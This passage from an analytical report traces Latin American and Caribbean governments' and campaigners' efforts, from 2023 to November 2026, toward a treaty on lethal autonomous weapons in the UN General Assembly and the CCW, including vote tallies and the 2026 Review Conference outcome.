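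The phrase about law enforcement could mean that armed criminals will overwhelm the police, or that the police will acquire autonomous weapons. Jones allowed for both when he told the conference that the weapons would affect how the region polices communities and secures its borders, according to TTT's *Human Impacts Of Autonomous Weapons In The Region*. Most Caribbean speakers worried about criminals, while human rights groups have tended to worry about the police. At the time of the Costa Rica conference, Amnesty International warned about growing autonomy in police equipment, including software that predicts crime. A ban on autonomous weapons used against people could address both concerns, but only if the treaty applied in peacetime as well as in war.

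The governments named race, ethnicity, nationality, class, religion, gender and age as grounds of discrimination. They did not name disability, which had been central to Muñoz and Díaz's argument in 2020 and here falls under "other status".

The Belén Communiqué named only the CCW as a forum, while the Caribbean governments encouraged work in "the UN General Assembly and other inclusive multilateral forums". Every CARICOM state already has a vote in the Assembly, where no single opponent can block a decision. Human Rights Watch added that the Assembly could consider questions that the Geneva talks had neglected, including proliferation. The July workshop had promoted CCW membership, and the September declaration does not rule it out, but a government that can already vote in the Assembly has less reason to ratify the CCW for the sake of its talks in Geneva.

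The declaration also asks international organisations, companies and universities for money, technical help and training, because a small foreign ministry can have a vote without having the staff to prepare for negotiations. The need for this help soon became apparent when the UN asked every member state for its views on autonomous weapons in February 2024. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN report covering submissions received by 25 May, includes replies from two small island states, Fiji and Kiribati, but none from CARICOM or its members. In August, Automated Decision Research counted CARICOM's declaration among the submissions, so it presumably arrived late.

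### The argument from organised crime

Five months before the conference, CARICOM's heads of government declared a "War on Guns" and complained about illegal exports from the United States (SKNIS, *Declaration by Heads of Government War on Guns*, 2023). Speakers in Port of Spain presented autonomous weapons as the next stage of the same problem.

Ronald Sanders, Antigua and Barbuda's ambassador to Washington, developed this argument most fully in his address. In a shortened version, *Caribbean, let's ban lethal autonomous weapons*, Sanders (2023) asked readers to imagine a drone that uses facial recognition to find and kill one person. Drug traffickers could send it after a judge, a police officer or a politician. Caribbean borders are mostly open sea and hard to patrol, and governments could not afford the new police units and intelligence work that such a threat would require. He proposed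 that Caribbean states ban imports of autonomous weapons without waiting for a treaty, punish possession and trafficking heavily, and punish use more heavily still. The declaration instead puts a global instrument before "subsequent national legislation".

Sanders is right that small states can pass such laws without anyone's permission, but it is doubtful that they would achieve much. It was already illegal to export the guns that the heads of government complained about, and they arrived anyway. An import ban also doesn't stop people from making weapons at home. The national security minister, Fitzgerald Hinds, reminded reporters that police in Trinidad had found 3D-printed guns on 30 August, a week before the conference. A gang could similarly make an autonomous weapon from an ordinary drone and downloaded software. A treaty would probably help more with weapons that only an arms company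 can build, because it could limit how many exist to be stolen or smuggled.

The evidence does not support treating autonomous weapons as an existing domestic problem, as campaigners sometimes do. On the first day of the conference, Armour said there were no current reports of such weapons in Trinidad and Tobago and declined to predict when they might reach the Caribbean, according to the Trinidad Guardian's *TT leads way on draft policy against AI weaponry*. The Mexican state of Zacatecas has bought an armed robot, but a person operates it remotely, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Two years after the conference, Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) still referred only to the "expected use" of autonomous weapons in law enforcement.

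The Zacatecas robot is still relevant as a precursor. Orr told the conference that many remote-controlled weapons could become autonomous through "just" a software update or a change in military doctrine. If so, governments may have little warning, which is a fair argument for making rules early. Gangs and smuggled guns are already in the region, but their link to autonomous weapons is still a prediction.

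### Paraguay and the Organization of American States

After the two regional conferences, campaigners had to persuade individual governments to act on what they had signed. In Paraguay, most of this work was done by TEDIC, a digital-rights organisation that had joined Stop Killer Robots in 2020. When the UN sent a letter asking for views in February 2024, TEDIC used it as a reason to approach the foreign and defence ministries, the National Defence Council and the science committees of both houses of Congress. It brought state institutions together on 10 April, and María Pía Devoto of SEHLAC briefed them by video, according to TEDIC's *We urge Paraguay and UN member states to regulate autonomous weapons* (2024).

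The clearest product was a 2024 civil-society statement, TEDIC's *Detengamos la deshumanización digital* ("Let's stop digital dehumanisation"). TEDIC and its partners, including Amnesty International's Paraguayan branch, urged the government to negotiate a treaty. They also asked for a comprehensive law on personal data, which reflects TEDIC's usual work and is not among the main points of either regional text. The UN printed the statement in its report.

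The government was slower to act, and the report contains no separate reply from Paraguay, which appears only in a joint submission by 22 Ibero-American countries. In an undated summary of its work, TEDIC credits the statement to "joint working groups" formed with civil society and the state, but the UN lists only non-governmental organisations as its authors. The state did show some interest that April, when Admiral Cíbar Benítez, the minister in charge of the National Defence Council, attended Austria's conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna. TEDIC also took part.

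In June 2024 Paraguay hosted the General Assembly of the Organization of American States (OAS). TEDIC showed an exhibition on digital dehumanisation at three side events: a human rights seminar, a women's assembly and a civil-society fair. People from the seminar then marched to the OAS meeting. TEDIC's *Re(x)sisting digital dehumanization* gives attendance as more than 300 at each event, but also as just over 100 at the seminar and 140 at the women's assembly, so 300 may be the total. At the fair TEDIC met Hazel Villalobos of FUNPADEM, the foundation that had helped organise the Costa Rica conference, and they made a campaign video together.

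TEDIC's account mentions no OAS decision on autonomous weapons that year. The OAS General Assembly had passed a resolution in 2023 that Orr later listed among the region's efforts on the subject. The events in Asunción gave the campaign publicity and contacts, but there is no sign that they changed any government's position.

TEDIC made slightly more progress in Congress. Deputy Raúl Benítez became the first Paraguayan legislator to sign Stop Killer Robots' parliamentary pledge, in which members promise to support negotiations on a new international law. TEDIC's *Expanding Frontiers for the Stop Killer Robots Campaign* reports that Deputy Johanna Ortega followed. Ignacio Iramain signed later, bringing the total to three of Congress's 125 members, and the pledge commits only those who sign it. The campaign also wants national laws to restrict the development, production and export of autonomous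 weapons, but TEDIC's summary of its work includes no such law.

In December 2024 Paraguay voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. TEDIC's *The automation of warfare through Killer Robots* describes the vote as following the campaign's recommendations. TEDIC's meetings may have helped officials understand the issue, but 166 countries voted for the resolution, most without meeting TEDIC, so Paraguay might have done the same.

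### Argentina's Chamber of Deputies

In Argentina, the initiative came from legislators. In 2022 Margarita Stolbizer and three other deputies proposed that the Chamber declare its deep concern about the militarisation of AI (Stolbizer, El Sukaria and colleagues (2022)). Stolbizer then took the subject to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, as co-rapporteur for its resolution on autonomous weapons. The memorandum for the draft resolution cites the special communiqué of the Ibero-American summit as a sign of the urgent need for a binding treaty (Inter-Parliamentary Union (2023)). The union adopted the resolution at its 2024 assembly in Geneva, with two Paraguayan deputies present.

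Later that year Stolbizer tried again at home. *Proyecto de declaración* (Stolbizer, 2024) asked the Chamber to support a recent statement by the Argentine foreign ministry in Geneva and to express "deep concern" about the use of autonomous weapons. One of her reasons was that biased target profiles could harm women and people with disabilities more than others. A footnote links to a paper on the campaign's website that appears to be the one Muñoz and Díaz wrote for SEHLAC in 2020. Because she used and cited the network's research, the footnote is better evidence of its influence than similar wording would be.

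In her reasons, she also notes that Argentina voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in December 2023, and she urges the country to support negotiations on a new international rule. The text she put to the Chamber was weaker. It endorsed the ministry's view that the regulatory framework should be "sufficiently robust" and strike a balance that protects innocent life, a position that a government could hold while opposing a treaty.

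On 12 November 2024 the foreign affairs and science committees recommended the draft with small changes, according to the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Orden del Día Nº 647* (2024). They turned the declaration into a resolution and reduced "deep concern" to "concern". The signatories came from across a divided Chamber and included Santiago Cafiero, foreign minister in the previous Peronist government, and deputies from President Javier Milei's party. The mild wording probably made this cross-party support possible. The Chamber later issued the text as its own resolution, which put one house of Congress on record as concerned about autonomous weapons but did not ask the government to negotiate a treaty.

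## The region in UN negotiations, 2023 to November 2026

After the two regional conferences of 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments pressed for a treaty in the CCW in Geneva and the General Assembly in New York at the same time, because neither forum was enough by itself. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW, so a protocol agreed there could restrain the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons, but any one of them can block it. The General Assembly decides by vote and includes the Caribbean governments outside the CCW. However, its resolutions are not binding, and the major military powers could ignore a treaty negotiated there.

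### The votes in New York

The Assembly has voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. States vote on each one twice, first in the First Committee and about a month later in the full Assembly (the plenary). Attendance varies, so the two totals can differ even when no state has changed its position.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Plenary (for, against, abstaining) | Regional states in the plenary |
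|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | 27 for, 6 not voting |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | 30 for, Nicaragua abstaining, 2 not voting |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Argentina and Nicaragua abstaining, none against |

The committee figures for the first two years come from Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) and *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives both totals for 2025. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that 163 states voted for the latest resolution in the First Committee on 29 October 2026. That is seven more than in the committee a year earlier.

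No regional state voted against any of the three resolutions in the plenary. According to the United Nations record, six were among the 26 UN members that missed the vote on 22 December 2023: Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Belize, Dominica, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Venezuela. The first five belong to CARICOM, which had issued its own declaration three months earlier, so their absence probably did not reflect opposition. A year later, Dominica and Venezuela were the only states in the region to miss the vote, and Venezuela co-sponsored the 2025 resolution.

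Fewer governments sponsored the resolutions than voted for them. Austria led the sponsors in 2024 and 2025. Nine of the 27 sponsors in 2024 came from the region: Antigua and Barbuda, Brazil, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico, and Trinidad and Tobago. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists 12 regional states among that year's 31 sponsors. Barbados, Colombia, Cuba, and Venezuela had joined, and Antigua and Barbuda had dropped out. Two CARICOM members sponsored the resolution each year, which is few for a group that had asked the Assembly to take up the subject.

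The large majorities do not show how many states want a treaty. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 although it opposed a treaty. In 2024 states agreed only to hold two days of informal consultations in New York, which 96 countries attended in May 2025. In December 2025 they ordered no more consultations, but encouraged "further exchanges" and asked the CCW's parties to finish their work on the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations".

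Stop Killer Robots found both texts extremely disappointing. It blamed the weakness of the 2024 resolution on "a small number of highly-militarised states" that had demanded changes. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so the sponsors must have accepted those changes to win more votes or to avoid conflict with the CCW.

### Argentina and Nicaragua

Argentina used to be one of the region's firmer supporters of a treaty. By 2017 it had called for a ban, and it co-sponsored the draft Protocol VI in 2022 and voted for the Assembly's first two resolutions. On 1 December 2025 it abstained, along with China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025).

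Argentina does not appear to have given a reason. It is not on Reaching Critical Will's list of states that explained their votes on the resolution. Argentina's *Explicación de voto*, on conventional weapons, does not mention the resolution either. In it, the government distanced itself from references in other texts to the UN's 2030 development agenda, the Pact for the Future and gender.

The government explained its thinking more clearly in its main statement to the First Committee that autumn. Argentina said it wanted to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons, keep humans responsible for the use of force, and balance legitimate defence needs with the protection of human life. It hoped that states with diverging approaches would reach a consensus, but it did not ask for a treaty. The Chamber of Deputies had endorsed similar language about balance a year earlier.

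President Milei's alignment with Washington is a likely explanation for Argentina's abstention in 2025. Milei took office in December 2023, and Argentina still voted yes that month and again in 2024, as did the United States. In 2025 the United States voted no and Argentina abstained. On the same day, Argentina abstained on a resolution about military AI that the United States opposed, and both countries voted against one on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Argentina still voted that year for resolutions supporting the Arms Trade Treaty and the Mine Ban Treaty, so it has not turned against disarmament treaties in general.

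Nicaragua voted yes in 2023 and abstained in 2024 and 2025. It is not listed among the states that explained their 2025 votes either. It may have been following Russia, which voted against the resolution each time. On the day of the 2025 vote, Nicaragua also joined Russia, China, Iran and North Korea in opposing a resolution on nuclear disarmament. If both guesses are right, Argentina and Nicaragua both abstained because they were following rival powers, and their abstentions had little to do with autonomous weapons.

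### Brazil's statement and the rolling text

In Geneva, Brazil led efforts to organise support for negotiations. Its ambassador Flávio Damico chaired the expert group in 2023. Later that year the CCW's parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. Governments could therefore work on the content of the rules before deciding whether to make them binding. The Netherlands took over as chair in 2024 and drafted the elements as a "rolling text", which it revised from session to session.

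In September 2025 Brazil told the group that 42 states considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations and were "ready to move ahead". *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) lists them. Twelve are Latin American: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Mexico, Panama, Peru and Uruguay. France and Germany also joined, although in 2018 they had proposed a political declaration instead of a treaty.

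To get that breadth, Brazil had to accept less than the region had asked for in 2023. The 42 states wanted to negotiate "an instrument" but did not say it should be binding. The rolling text also lacked the ban on weapons that target people that CARICOM had called for in its declaration, and Stop Killer Robots complained about the omission. The campaign still wanted negotiations to start and hoped to add the ban once they were under way.

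No CARICOM state joined the statement. Most of them are outside the CCW, but they could still have joined as observers, as Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand did. Argentina did not join either, and three months later it abstained in New York.

Cuba's absence is harder to interpret. It had called for a ban since 2014 and sponsored the Assembly's resolution that same autumn. In March 2026 it was among the 26 countries that spoke most often in the expert group, as were Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama. Cuba may have thought the rolling text too weak a basis for negotiating a ban, which would fit its refusal to join the vaguely worded statement of October 2022.

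Support for the text grew quickly over the following year. By the end of 2025, 46 states had backed it as a basis for negotiations. Another 26 did so in March 2026, when the African members of the CCW made a joint statement. At the group's last session, which began on 31 August, Brazil presented an updated statement from 47 countries, which added four more. Automated Decision Research put the total at 76 states, including a majority of the CCW's members (70 of 128). It also counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument in general, though some of the 76 had not yet said they wanted a binding result.

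### The text of September 2026

The session ended in the early hours of 5 September with an agreed text that had been "significantly watered down", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) reported that American and Russian delegates had pressed to delete or soften provisions that most states supported. One person familiar with the talks told the Washington Post that "it was death by a thousand paper cuts". Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for new law, but Human Rights Watch also reported that the text had been weakened.

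According to Automated Decision Research, the 76 supporters had endorsed versions of the text dated from May 2025 to 31 August 2026, before the last round of cuts. They might still have accepted the weaker version as a starting point, since it kept a set of elements for a possible instrument, but they had not said so.

AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed the text. This is the number of parties to the CCW. A text passes by consensus when nobody present objects, so the figure does not mean that 128 governments endorsed it.

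### Competing plans for 2027 and after

The expert group's mandate was due to expire at the end of 2026, so the CCW's Review Conference in November had to decide what would follow. In October, Brazil, Mexico and Panama, together with Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, formally proposed negotiations on a new protocol. Under their proposal, an expert group would meet for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The seven states asked only that negotiators build on the conclusions and elements agreed in September, and did not list any weapons to prohibit or restrict.

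Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the committee handling the subject at the conference, proposed a slower plan on 23 October. It called for 15 days of negotiation in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, when the draft protocol would be ready. This allowed five more days of talks than the seven states wanted but finished a year later. Schialer was looking for a text that the whole conference could accept, so his plan did not necessarily represent Peru's national position. Peru had joined Brazil's statement the year before.

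Løvold expected the United States and Russia to push for something much weaker than either plan: voluntary measures instead of binding law, a consensus rule that gave each of them a veto, and more talks without a firm deadline. Brazil and its partners disagreed with Schialer only about how long a protocol would take to write, whereas voluntary measures would rule out a binding result from the start.

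Cuba's long-standing demand for a ban went further than either the seven states' plan or Schialer's. The seven states' plan could have led either to a ban or to a protocol with only mild restrictions. Governments that support a "treaty" may therefore want very different things, and the seven states put off arguing over its terms until negotiations had begun.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

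The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). He had set the end of 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference. Diplomats had expected it to object to the practice of letting observer organisations such as the European Union speak, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026).

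The talks overran into the morning of Saturday 21 November. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, so states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). They have until 2028 to do so, with meetings due in March and August 2027. They did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding, and a later CCW meeting would have to adopt it as a protocol.

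Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that she urged countries to begin work the following Monday on as strong an instrument as possible. Her praise has some basis, because governments could discuss only the elements of an instrument under the previous mandate and are now supposed to produce the instrument itself by a fixed date.

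The verb may also matter less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and its work led to a treaty in 2024. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, while the CCW's experts do not know what form their document will take.

Campaigners were scathing. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who had attended the Costa Rica conference in 2023, called the result "an empty agreement". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was milder, saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

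The lost commitment to a protocol is a more serious problem than the time the work will take, since Schialer's plan would also have run until 2028. Without that commitment, delegates could spend two years writing detailed rules and then find that Russia or the United States will accept them only as voluntary guidance. Because the group must work by consensus, either country could also weaken the rules during the negotiations, as both did in September.

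### Whether to leave the CCW

The November decision strengthens the case for moving to another forum. Seventy of the CCW's parties had backed negotiations, but one country kept the word out of the report. Stop Killer Robots had argued in 2024 for a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". A majority in the General Assembly could open negotiations, as one did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

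The Assembly could also cover more of what the region cares about. Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* recommended using the 2025 consultations to discuss human rights and ethics, including the risk of biased or discriminatory results, and recommended that governments go beyond general concern and discuss concrete rules. The Assembly could also discuss policing and crime, which Caribbean governments had raised in Port of Spain.

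Russia has consistently opposed such a move. In 2023 it said the Assembly's resolution would undermine the expert group, which it considered the only suitable forum, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Two years later it complained that the New York consultations had merely repeated "well known positions by a limited number of participating States", as UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025) records. The first argument is hard to take seriously because Russia was itself obstructing the group's work. The second is stronger. Half the UN's members attended the consultations, more than usually speak in Geneva, but the meeting led to neither negotiations nor a second round.

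A better reason for staying is that the military powers take part in the talks. The nuclear ban treaty had 74 parties by October 2025, and none of them has nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China might likewise stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated without them. Such a treaty could still stigmatise the weapons, as campaigners say the Mine Ban Treaty did for landmines. That precedent looked less secure by late 2025, however, when several countries reportedly intended to leave the landmine treaty.

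It is also uncertain how many governments would follow the region out of the CCW. The 47 states behind Brazil's 2026 statement spoke of negotiations "within the CCW" and of working towards "a consensus outcome". They included European governments that might not join talks if Washington boycotted them. The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028 before trying anything else.

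The region could also stay in the CCW and avoid the consensus rule at the first step. Under Article 8, a conference on a new protocol, open to all states, needs the support of only a majority of the parties, and the 70 that backed negotiations would be enough. They would first have to agree to override Russia's objection, which none of Brazil's joint statements asked them to do, and the conference might still require consensus to adopt the protocol. But the region could test its majority without giving up on the forum that includes the main military powers.
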